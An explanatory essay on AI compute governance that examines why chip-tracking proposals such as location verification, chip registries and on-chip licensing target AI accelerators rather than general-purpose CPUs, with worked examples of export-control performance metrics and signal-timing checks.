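# Why AI Chip Tracking Leaves Out General-Purpose CPUs, and Whether It Matters

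## CPUs, AI accelerators and the idea of governing chips

AI chip tracking refers to proposals to keep track of the processors that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence. Depending on the proposal, officials would check where a chip is, record who owns it, or require a digital licence before it works at full speed. Nearly all the proposals concern accelerators, which are chips built mainly for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. They mostly leave out the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in every computer, phone and server. In recent years, though, CPU makers have added circuits that do the same kind of arithmetic as an accelerator.

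### What a CPU does

A CPU runs a program by fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it, carrying it out and moving on to the next, billions of times a second. Each instruction does something small, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, copying a value, or jumping to another part of the program depending on the result of a comparison. Almost all software consists of long sequences of these steps, so the same CPU can run a spreadsheet, a database or an operating system.

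Ordinary programs branch constantly, and each step often needs the result of the one before. Designers therefore spend much of a CPU's area on circuits that keep a single sequence of instructions moving, such as caches, which keep recently used data nearby. A CPU contains several cores, each of which can run its own sequence. A phone may have eight cores, and a large server chip may have a hundred or more.

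AI data centres need CPUs too. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, a single CPU often coordinates the work of four or more AI chips. The CPU prepares the data and passes the heavy arithmetic to those chips. But moving large amounts of data between chips creates bottlenecks, which matter most when a user is waiting for a chatbot to reply. Code that hands calculations to a separate chip is also harder to write than code that does them on the CPU. Chip designers have responded to these problems by making the CPU itself better at AI arithmetic.

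### Why AI is largely matrix multiplication

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list. To get each number in the new list, the computer multiplies every input by a number called a weight and adds up the results.

For example, a layer might have two inputs, 2 and 3, and two outputs. If the weights for the first output are 4 and 1, that output is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. If the weights for the second are 5 and 2, it is 2 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 16. The weights form a grid of numbers, which mathematicians call a matrix, and calculating the outputs from the inputs and this grid is called matrix multiplication. Networks also contain other steps, such as replacing negative outputs with zero, but these usually take far less arithmetic.

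Real layers have thousands of inputs and outputs, and a large language model has billions of weights. In the simplest design, which uses every weight each time, a model with 10 billion weights needs roughly 10 billion multiplications and as many additions for each word or word fragment it processes. Running a finished model is called inference. Training, which sets the weights, needs further matrix multiplications to work out how each weight should change, and repeats the whole procedure over an enormous amount of text or images.

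The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The chipmaker Qualcomm (2024) places this operation at the core of AI workloads. It suits specialized hardware because the totals do not depend on one another. A chip can compute the 11 and the 16 in the example at the same time, and with enough circuits it can compute thousands of outputs at once.

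An accelerator is a chip that takes advantage of this. *How to Evaluate Deep Neural Network Processors* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the typical design as an array of processing elements, each with its own multiply-accumulate units. An early example is the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Google has used in its data centres since 2015. Jouppi, Ni and colleagues report that its main component is a matrix unit with 65,536 multiply-accumulate circuits for 8-bit numbers.

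The most common accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Drawing a picture, like AI work, involves repeating the same calculation many times, and AI researchers found that graphics chips suited their needs. The name is now partly historical. In the main version of the H100, which NVIDIA (2022) announced as its ninth-generation data-centre GPU, only two of the 66 "texture processing clusters" can run graphics programs.

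### What a matrix engine adds to a CPU core

A matrix engine is a unit inside a processor that multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once. Suppose that the layer above has to process a further pair of inputs, 1 and 4, with the same weights. The job is now to multiply one two-by-two grid by another:

| Inputs | Output 1 (weights 4 and 1) | Output 2 (weights 5 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11 | 2 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 16 |
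| 1 and 4 | 1 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 8 | 1 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 13 |

A core that works element by element carries out the eight multiplications here as eight multiply-accumulate instructions, one after another. Each instruction needs two numbers, so the core reads each of the eight numbers in the two grids twice, for 16 reads in all. A matrix engine reads each number once and does all eight multiplications with a single instruction, using eight multipliers.

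The saving grows with the size of the block, because multiplying two *n* × *n* grids takes *n*³ multiply-accumulate steps, but the grids hold only 2*n*² numbers.

| Size of each grid | Multiply-accumulate steps | Numbers read, element by element | Numbers read, whole block at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 16 × 16 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 512 |
| *n* × *n* | *n*³ | 2*n*³ | 2*n*² |

The comparison somewhat overstates the matrix engine's advantage. Most CPUs already have vector units, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers, and a well-written program keeps some numbers inside the core for reuse. A matrix engine may also take several ticks of the chip's clock to process a large block. The gain is still considerable. In NVIDIA's preliminary figures for the H100, its matrix engines, called Tensor Cores, performed about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against 120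 trillion for the chip's standard arithmetic units.

Programs use a CPU's matrix engine through extra instructions, such as Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). The rest of the core is unchanged, so a server with such a CPU still runs databases and websites, and a customer who buys it for that purpose also gets the matrix engine.

### Governing AI through its hardware

Compute governance is the attempt to influence who can develop and run powerful AI, and on what terms, through the computing hardware it requires. For example, a government might want to keep the most capable systems from a military rival, or check that another country is following an agreement on large training runs. Supporters hope that hardware will be easier to track than software, which anyone can copy.

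Export controls have so far been the main tool for governing chips. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these controls, has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The weakness of such rules is that they apply mainly at the point of sale. Neither exporters nor officials have a reliable way to find out who holds a chip after it leaves the country, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper describes a smuggler who reportedly set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before sending them on to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers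 took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because it depends on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected.

Three tools come up repeatedly in proposals to close this gap.

- Location verification means checking where a chip is, for example by timing its signed replies to servers at known places. A quick reply shows that the chip cannot be far away.
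- A chip registry is a record of individual chips, their owners and their locations, updated at each transfer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends combining a central registry with location checks.
- On-chip licensing is a design in which a chip works fully only while it holds a valid, renewable digital licence. In the version that CNAS describes, the chip uses up its licence as it computes, then slows down or switches off.

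Location verification and on-chip licensing can both rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip, its firmware or its enclosure that help check or enforce a rule about the chip's use. CNAS gives the iPhone as a familiar example, since its hardware helps stop owners from installing unauthorised applications. A registry mainly involves keeping records, so it depends less on the chip's own functions, though its operators still need a way to tell chips apart.

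Some of this may soon become law in the United States. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to equip AI chips with a way to verify whether anyone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reported that negotiators were working in November 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes.

### How US rules measure a chip

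A rule about powerful chips needs a measure of power. The US measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. The formula includes the 2 because datasheets count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied, or in the longer one if they differ. A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores. TPP is therefore usually the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length.

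The H100 shows how this works, and also where a careless reader of datasheets can go wrong. NVIDIA lists the main version of the chip at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that speeds up the calculation when enough of a network's weights are zero. A footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that speeds without sparsity are half as high. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) treats the lower, "dense" kind of figure as the true performance of the hardware, and BIS likewise counts only dense calculations. The sum is therefore:

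1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 trillion operations per second

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

With 8-bit numbers the H100 is twice as fast, but the bit length is half as long, so the result is again 15,832. With 64-bit numbers the chip performs 67 trillion operations per second, which gives only 4,288. Where the results differ, BIS uses the highest, so the H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The 2023 rule set its main threshold at 4,800. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still uses TPP, making a value below 21,000 one of the conditions for case-by-case review of certain exports to China.

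BIS added a measure called performance density because buyers could otherwise get round the threshold by using a larger number of smaller chips. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area, roughly the area of its advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.

The same formula works for a CPU, though the datasheet seldom gives the number of operations per second. CSET calculates it by multiplying the operations each core can perform per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. For example, a hypothetical CPU with 50 cores running at 3 billion cycles per second, each performing 100 16-bit operations per cycle, would reach 15 trillion operations per second and have a TPP of 240. If a matrix engine in each core raised the count to 1,000 operations per cycle, the TPP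 would be 2,400. Like every TPP, these figures are theoretical maximums. CSET notes that a CPU would reach its maximum only if it never had to wait for memory and every operation were independent of the others, conditions that are hard to meet.

On paper, a CPU can thus move towards the range that export controls cover while remaining an ordinary server processor. Location checks, registries and chip licences are aimed at accelerators, but the general-purpose chips used alongside them are gaining the ability to do the same kind of arithmetic. The questions are whether anyone would find it worthwhile to use CPUs to get around the controls, and whether the drawbacks of including CPUs would outweigh the benefits.

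## Why the proposals single out accelerators

The main argument for concentrating on accelerators is that CPUs are too inefficient to replace them. CSET's *AI Chips* (2020) describes accelerators as tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs at training and running AI systems. A short companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan 2020), puts the training advantage at 10 to 1,000 times.

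### What the thousandfold figure compares

Khan measures cost-effectiveness, or how much calculation a buyer gets for the cost of making and running the chip. The range of 10 to 1,000 covers only the benefit of a specialised design. Khan counts newer manufacturing separately, as a further gain of at least ten times over a chip's typical three-year life, which gives the best AI chips a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times. The comparison applies only to AI work, and accelerators are slow and inefficient at many of the other jobs people buy CPUs for.

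CSET equates a thousandfold advantage with 26 years of improvement in CPUs. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so this implies one doubling every 2.6 years. At the same pace, a tenfold advantage equals less than nine years of improvement.

Where the true figure falls in Khan's range affects whether CPUs are a practical way around a ban. CSET wrote in 2020 that training a leading system could cost $100 million. If all of that went on computing, the same job on CPUs would cost $1 billion at the bottom of Khan's range and $100 billion at the top. A rich government might pay $1 billion for a single model, but hardly anyone would pay $100 billion.

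CSET attributes accelerators' advantage over CPUs only partly to parallel arithmetic. Accelerators also get data from memory faster, can be programmed in languages made for AI, and use less precise numbers, which need fewer transistors. A CPU's matrix engine shares the parallelism and the low precision. The figures predate Intel's server CPUs with such an engine, called AMX, so they are a poor guide to the newest CPUs.

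CSET left CPUs out of its definition of AI chips because of this efficiency gap. The definition includes GPUs, some chips designed for a single purpose, and field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after purchase. CSET acknowledges in a note that CPUs can run AI programs, but considers the specialised chips necessary for running cutting-edge systems quickly and efficiently. The definition also covers specialised cores that share a piece of silicon with other processors. Matrix engines are harder to classify because they are specialised circuits inside a general-purpose core.

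### Four properties of governable hardware

Developers want accelerators because they are efficient. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make computing power easier to govern than other ingredients of AI, such as data, algorithms and skilled people: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. The paper focuses on high-end data-centre chips intended for AI, but CPUs also share some of these properties.

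Large AI projects are detectable because they need so much equipment and electricity. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling. CPUs are less efficient, so a cluster of them would need more buildings and more power to do the same work and would, if anything, be easier to see. But it would be hard to recognise as an AI project, because most large data centres contain general-purpose hardware and satellite pictures may not be enough to tell whether anyone is using it for AI.

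Records from inside the data centre might help detect AI training on CPUs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use, network traffic and the activity of accelerator cores. A CPU cluster would still produce the power and network signals, and it would perform an unusually high proportion of multiply-accumulate operations, another sign of AI work. But Ansari found no systematic test of how well such software works when the operator is trying to evade detection.

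Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. People who want computing power have to own or rent chips, and a chip busy with one job, unlike software, cannot do another somewhere else at the same time. In this sense CPUs are just as excludable as GPUs. But a government achieves little by blocking a chip purchase if the buyer can easily get one elsewhere. CPUs are on sale almost everywhere, and the second-hand market for them is much larger than the market for used accelerators.

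Both kinds of chip are also quantifiable, since officials can count them and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. But a count of CPUs is weaker evidence of AI work. A company with 10,000 data-centre accelerators almost certainly uses most of them for AI or similar work, whereas a company with 10,000 server CPUs may be using them to process bank transactions. An inspector would have to find out what the CPUs were doing before concluding anything about AI from their number.

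The last property is a concentrated supply chain. According to the research group Epoch AI, one company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, and ASML supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. Chip design is also concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put NVIDIA's share of the data-centre GPU market at over 90%.

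The newest CPUs pass through some of the same bottlenecks as accelerators. Intel and AMD dominate the design of the leading models, and only a few factories can make them. Most CPUs use ordinary memory, so governments can't control them through the few suppliers of high-bandwidth memory. It would still be feasible to record new server CPUs as they left the factory, but keeping the record accurate would be hard once the chips had spread among a huge number of owners.

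None of the four properties rules CPUs out completely. Sastry and colleagues separately recommend excluding small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing. They are concerned about privacy, because people use computers in almost every part of their lives, and about the economy, which has benefited from people being able to do most computing without permission. They also want governments to leave out consumer hardware as far as possible.

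This recommendation clearly protects someone with a laptop, but it less clearly covers a warehouse of server CPUs training a large model, which is neither small-scale nor unrelated to AI. Sastry and colleagues expect that people without access to the best chips will try to use larger quantities of inferior ones, and they advise governments to periodically review which technologies they control.

### How the design documents set their scope

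Several papers examine in more detail how to build controls into hardware. They all focus on accelerators, but only some explain why.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the fullest explanation in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They are mainly worried about frontier systems, general-purpose AI at or near the limit of what is possible. Only a handful of companies develop these systems, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more and typically using very large numbers of advanced chips. O'Gara and colleagues consider it "both more feasible and more desirable" to govern these companies than the many start-ups and academics who also use AI hardware.

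They add that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000, so rules covering only these chips need not affect many other people. The total includes chips of every kind, even the cheapest, so the figure is not the ratio of accelerators to CPUs.

O'Gara and colleagues define relevant hardware to include more than accelerators, but their other examples are network cards and switches. They mention CPUs as a possible way around a rule that limited how many accelerators could exchange data directly. An operator might send the data through the CPUs instead and accept some loss of speed.

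*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an accelerator and a general-purpose CPU that checks the information going in and out. The (2024) report focuses on accelerators because their supply chain is extremely concentrated and because training a frontier model takes huge quantities of them. These are good reasons to start with accelerators, but they are not reasons to exclude CPUs.

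CNAS defines the scope of its proposals without arguing for it. Its 2024 paper, which summarises its longer report *Secure, Governable Chips*, describes hardware-enabled mechanisms as "built into data center AI hardware". Yet CNAS also lists Intel and AMD alongside NVIDIA among the firms whose chips already have many of the features needed for such controls. A lack of suitable security features is therefore unlikely to be why CNAS left CPUs out.

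Existing law has also shaped the choice. In October 2023 BIS asked for ideas for hardware that would limit the training of certain large models, and suggested that it might exempt chips with such hardware from export controls. A RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues took up the idea. An exemption is useful only for chips that the controls already cover, so it made sense to design the hardware for those chips.

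Ansari describes two of the designs in the RAND paper. In one, chips can communicate at high speed only within a fixed group. In the other, a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. The RAND researchers compared the second design to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks extra features on Intel's server CPUs, the kind of processor that the proposals leave out.

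Ansari surveys 20 mechanisms, focusing on hardware for training and running large neural networks, and does not explain why CPUs are omitted. Ansari acknowledges that the survey does not systematically cover quantum, optical or neuromorphic (brain-inspired) computers, but does not list CPUs among the omissions. CPUs appear in the survey mainly because they can host trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide data and programs from the rest of the machine. Ansari considers AMD's version less relevant to frontier AI because it works mainly on the CPU.

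### Unimportant, or just hard to track?

Supporters of the current focus on accelerators rely on two separate claims, that CPUs matter little for the most advanced AI and that tracking them would be too difficult or intrusive. Both claims currently support the same policy. If CPUs became much better at AI, the first claim would weaken but the second would remain. Governments would then be ignoring hardware that mattered because they could not easily control it.

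The reason of principle is strongest for frontier training. Besides the efficiency gap, communication matters, because chips that train a large model together must exchange a lot of data. Sastry and colleagues use this point to dismiss the chips in phones, which lack fast connections to one another. The point has less force against servers, since a data centre can install fast links whichever processors it uses. It may also be getting weaker for all hardware. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (roughly, weights) on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds.

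The case for singling out accelerators also depends on what a government is trying to prevent. Sastry and colleagues explain that developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of performance, but Sastry and colleagues also expect the best models to need more and more. A government that wants to stop a rival from building the best models may be able to leave out CPUs as long as they remain far behind accelerators. The falling requirement matters more if the government is worried about one particular dangerous capability, because CPUs could eventually meet that requirement without catching up to accelerators.

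Some specialised models already need relatively little computing. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth as many as models like GPT-4. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences because they could be used to design weapons.

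By a rough calculation, a thousand CPUs like the hypothetical 50-core chip with a TPP of 2,400, all running at full speed, would reach 10²³ operations in about eight days but need 21 years to reach 10²⁶. Real programs would take longer, but an organisation with no hope of completing the larger job might still manage the smaller one.

The argument in principle for leaving out CPUs is even weaker when it comes to running finished models. Sastry and colleagues accept that hardware controls could not reliably stop people from running a few copies of a small model, and they recommend other policies for that problem. The argument for leaving out CPUs here is mostly that they would be difficult to include.

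Mueller makes a more radical criticism, which Ansari calls the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Mueller regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require total control over distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. If Mueller is right, adding CPUs to the proposals would not make them workable. The main reply, from Sastry and colleagues, is that a large share of frontier AI computing happens in relatively few data centres, so governments can influence it without controlling everything else.

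### Does advanced AI need specialised chips?

The principled case for singling out accelerators depends on the assumption that advanced AI requires specialised hardware. Nearly all leading researchers use such hardware, but this may be only because it is the most convenient option for current methods. These methods multiply whole matrices, even though a given input may activate only a small part of the network. A program that could predict which parts would activate could skip the rest. It would do much less arithmetic, but in a less regular pattern that suits a CPU better than an accelerator. One research group used this approach to train some networks faster on a CPU than on a data-centre GPU.

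If the approach spread, the current proposals would target the wrong chips. Existing CPU-based supercomputers would become useful for AI, and Intel and AMD would matter more to governments. People who could not buy accelerators might turn to second-hand CPUs, which no registry would cover.

The CPU method will probably not be widely adopted. The transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, took over almost every area of AI within about three years, and the CPU method has had nothing like that success. It works only for designs in which a small part of the network responds to each input, and it may not scale to the largest models.

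These doubts are about whether developers will adopt a new algorithm that suits CPUs. They do not apply to matrix engines, which make CPUs better at the calculations developers already use.

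## How location checks, registries and chip licences work, and what changes on a CPU

Location checks, registries and chip licences work best on a chip that holds its own secret key, stays in one place, belongs to a company and can be shut off without stopping the rest of the machine. An accelerator in a data centre fits this description fairly well. CPUs have much of the same security hardware, but they move and change owners more often, and the rest of the machine can't run without them.

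### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The chip holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge. This is normally a random number, so the chip can't prepare its reply in advance.
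2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Other landmark servers do the same, and the regulator combines their results.

The signal has to travel in both directions, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A draft on proving a device's location, circulated at the internet standards body IETF (2026), gives the typical speed of a signal in optical fibre as 200,000 kilometres per second. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the limit is:

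200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, because part of the 10 milliseconds is spent on processing, queues and indirect cable routes. A slow reply proves very little, since a reply that took 100 milliseconds would allow a distance of 10,000 km, a quarter of the way round the Earth.

The calculation assumes the signal travels through fibre the whole way. Radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second, which raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km. O'Gara and colleagues mention satellite links as one way to get a reply back faster than expected, so a cautious regulator would use the higher speed.

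Each reply places the chip inside a circle around the server, and with several servers the chip must be where the circles overlap. To enforce an export ban, a regulator may only need to know which country the chip is in. The Chinese mainland is over 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds is not on the mainland, even if the signal travels at the higher speed.

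IAPS estimates that such methods can locate a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method. GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but a cheat can fake its signals with equipment costing about $200. The signals also often fail to get through the walls of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a small test of the timing method. The test measured round-trip times to a cloud machine from public measuring points and compared them with 11 false data-centre locations around the world. The times were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the 11 false ones. One of the 169 measuring points that responded reported an impossibly fast reply because its owner had registered it at the wrong place, so a regulator would need to be sure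 where its own servers were.

### What the check needs and where it fails

Apart from the key, the check needs firmware that answers challenges, a network connection and landmark servers reasonably close by. IAPS estimated that a simple software version would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a later estimate of under $1 million for the firmware alone and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the big chipmakers' profits.

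Avellar and Grunewald point out that the system starts working only when someone installs the chip and connects it to a network, so it would not detect a diversion during shipping or storage until the chip came online.

Honest replies also vary in speed, because they normally pass through the host computer's operating system, its network card and the public internet, any of which can cause a delay. The regulator has to allow for the slowest honest replies, and Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) calculate in *5G CATS* that each extra millisecond of tolerance adds about 100 km of uncertainty about the chip's location. They propose building a 5G radio into the accelerator's package, so that replies bypass the host computer. In their simulations, a low-delay 5G service cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, less than a tenth of that on ordinary 5G, which still leaves about 260 km of uncertainty.

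The key is the most serious weakness. If an owner can copy it into another device, that device can answer from an approved location while the real chip runs elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes protecting the key as the main security issue. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes recognising a chip by its physical quirks instead, which would be harder to copy. Owners could also try to relay messages over unusually direct connections or attack the landmark servers.

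Sometimes the check will fail to locate a chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then treat the chip as if it were in a restricted place. IAPS likewise lists a chip that stops reporting as a reason for suspicion. This is sensible for data-centre accelerators, which are expensive and usually online.

### Is it ready for accelerators?

The technology's readiness is disputed even for accelerators. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

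Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Foster, they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

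Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said in 2025 that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of the technology needed for location verification, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on the H100 and that NVIDIA is developing its own. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, quotes an earlier NVIDIA statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

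Trade associations also argue that someone should validate the technology worldwide before the law requires it. The Center for AI Safety calls this a catch-22, since the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. But a prototype shows only that an H100 can answer a challenge when its owner cooperates, not how often a worldwide system would wrongly flag honest owners or miss determined smugglers.

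NVIDIA's public position has since changed. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had "developed and deployed" software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

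Fleet Intelligence is weak evidence that enforcement would work, because customers choose whether to use it. Rajaraman and colleagues note that the data centre's operator installs the reporting program and can also disable or remove it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which considers checks between rival states, warns that chips with inadequate security may need replacing. The industry's claim of infeasibility looks too strong for a basic check on cooperative owners, but its complaint about the lack of testing is fairer.

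### Locating a CPU

CPUs would not need entirely new hardware for a location check. Most recent PCs and servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and signs statements about the machine. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a TPM as one place to keep the key for checks on accelerators. In some computers, though, the TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, so its signature identifies the board, and the owner could move the CPU to another machine without affecting the result of the check.

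Server CPUs offer a more direct method called attestation, in which the processor signs a report about itself and the software it is running. Intel's version is part of TDX and AMD's is part of SEV-SNP. Both protect a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others, from the software that manages the server. A customer who rents the virtual machine can ask for a signed report and check that it comes from a genuine processor before sending confidential data to the virtual machine.

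The same process could support a location check. The landmark server would send its challenge to the virtual machine, which would include it in the report for the CPU to sign. Producing a full report takes time, which would loosen the limit on how far away the CPU could be. A practical system would therefore probably use the report only once, to certify a key that can sign challenges faster.

CPUs already help check accelerators in a similar way. Ansari describes a setup where the H100 produces an attestation report and a protected area of a CPU verifies it.

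None of this makes a CPU's key safe from its owner. Intel and AMD built these features mainly to protect customers from whoever runs the server, but a regulator would have to worry about an owner who can take the machine apart. Ansari lists several attacks on SGX, Intel's older protection system, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, and considers them a sign of how difficult such protection is in practice.

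Laptops are harder to locate than servers. They generally lack TDX and SEV-SNP, so the check would have to rely on the TPM, and they often use wireless connections. In simulations by Rajaraman and colleagues, replies over ordinary 5G took about 27 to 57 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, the laptop could be up to 2,700 km away for the fastest of these replies and up to 5,700 km away for the slowest. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so many replies would be too slow to distinguish a laptop in one city from a laptop in the other.

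Laptops are supposed to move, and better timing would not solve that problem. An accelerator registered to a data centre in Singapore has no obvious reason to be in China, but a consultant from Singapore may take a laptop to Beijing for a week. The regulator would need a rule about how long each machine could stay in each country, and checking compliance would mean tracking the laptop's owner.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a less revealing location check, in which a secure device times the signals itself, works out where it is and reports only that it is in an allowed area. This would partly protect travellers' privacy, but someone would still have to decide which areas were allowed for a laptop.

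A more basic difficulty is that some of the factory equipment, laboratory instruments and ships' systems that run on CPUs have no internet connection. A regulator that treated a missing response as a violation would accuse many honest owners, but one that ignored it would let anyone escape the check by unplugging the network cable.

CPUs behind firewalls are easier to deal with. A firewall usually blocks connections that start outside the network, but IAPS notes that either the chip or the landmark server can begin the exchange, so the machine could make the first contact. Some companies send all their traffic through a gateway in another country, which slows the reply and makes the location less precise, but doesn't make the computer seem closer to the landmark server than it is.

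In a private data centre, the owner controls the network. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that timing signals are easier to fake there. Some operators also disconnect their data centres from the internet for security, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question even for accelerators.

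One answer is to put a trusted landmark inside the building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* allows one secure device to serve as a landmark for another, and the IETF draft discusses locating a machine by its distance from one whose position is known. Someone would have to confirm the landmark's position, perhaps by visiting. This could work for a warehouse full of server CPUs, but it is unlikely to work for every office with a server in a cupboard.

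### One accelerator's life in a registry

A chip's registry entry would begin at the factory. Sastry and colleagues suggest adding a unique physical identifier during production, although they consider the cheapest safe way to do this an open question. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a cryptographic identifier, either in the hardware or linked to the firmware. The entry in IAPS's outline also includes the company that bought the chip and the country where it is used.

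Suppose the chip goes to a company that builds servers. The builder sells the finished server to a distributor, which sells it to a reseller, which sells it to a data centre in Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a few large distributors dominate their part of this trade, while the resellers are mostly small firms spread around the world. At each sale, the seller reports the transfer and the registry operator changes the name on the entry.

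*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding a chip's last recorded owner responsible if it goes missing. A reseller who sold the chip without reporting the sale would remain liable, so resellers would have a good reason to report. Under current US rules, according to Avellar and Grunewald, NVIDIA and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They do have a duty to investigate warning signs. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but tracing a chip through their records may require help from their governments.

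The record could be false, so inspectors need to compare it with real chips. Looking at labels is not enough. A 2026 indictment alleges that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro used non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests, in which officials pick a serial number from the registry and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. They expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 GPUs, about 0.45% were replaced each year, or roughly five chips.

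Officials could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an owner has diverted one chip in ten, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one diverted chip. If the owner has diverted only one in a thousand, the chance is 3%. Random checks are therefore good at detecting the large diversions that matter most for frontier training, but they often miss small ones.

The Malaysian data centre may eventually want to sell the chip. The strictest rules for such a sale are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a world that has decided to halt the most dangerous AI development. It requires at least 14 days' notice of a transfer, even within one country. An international body must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it.

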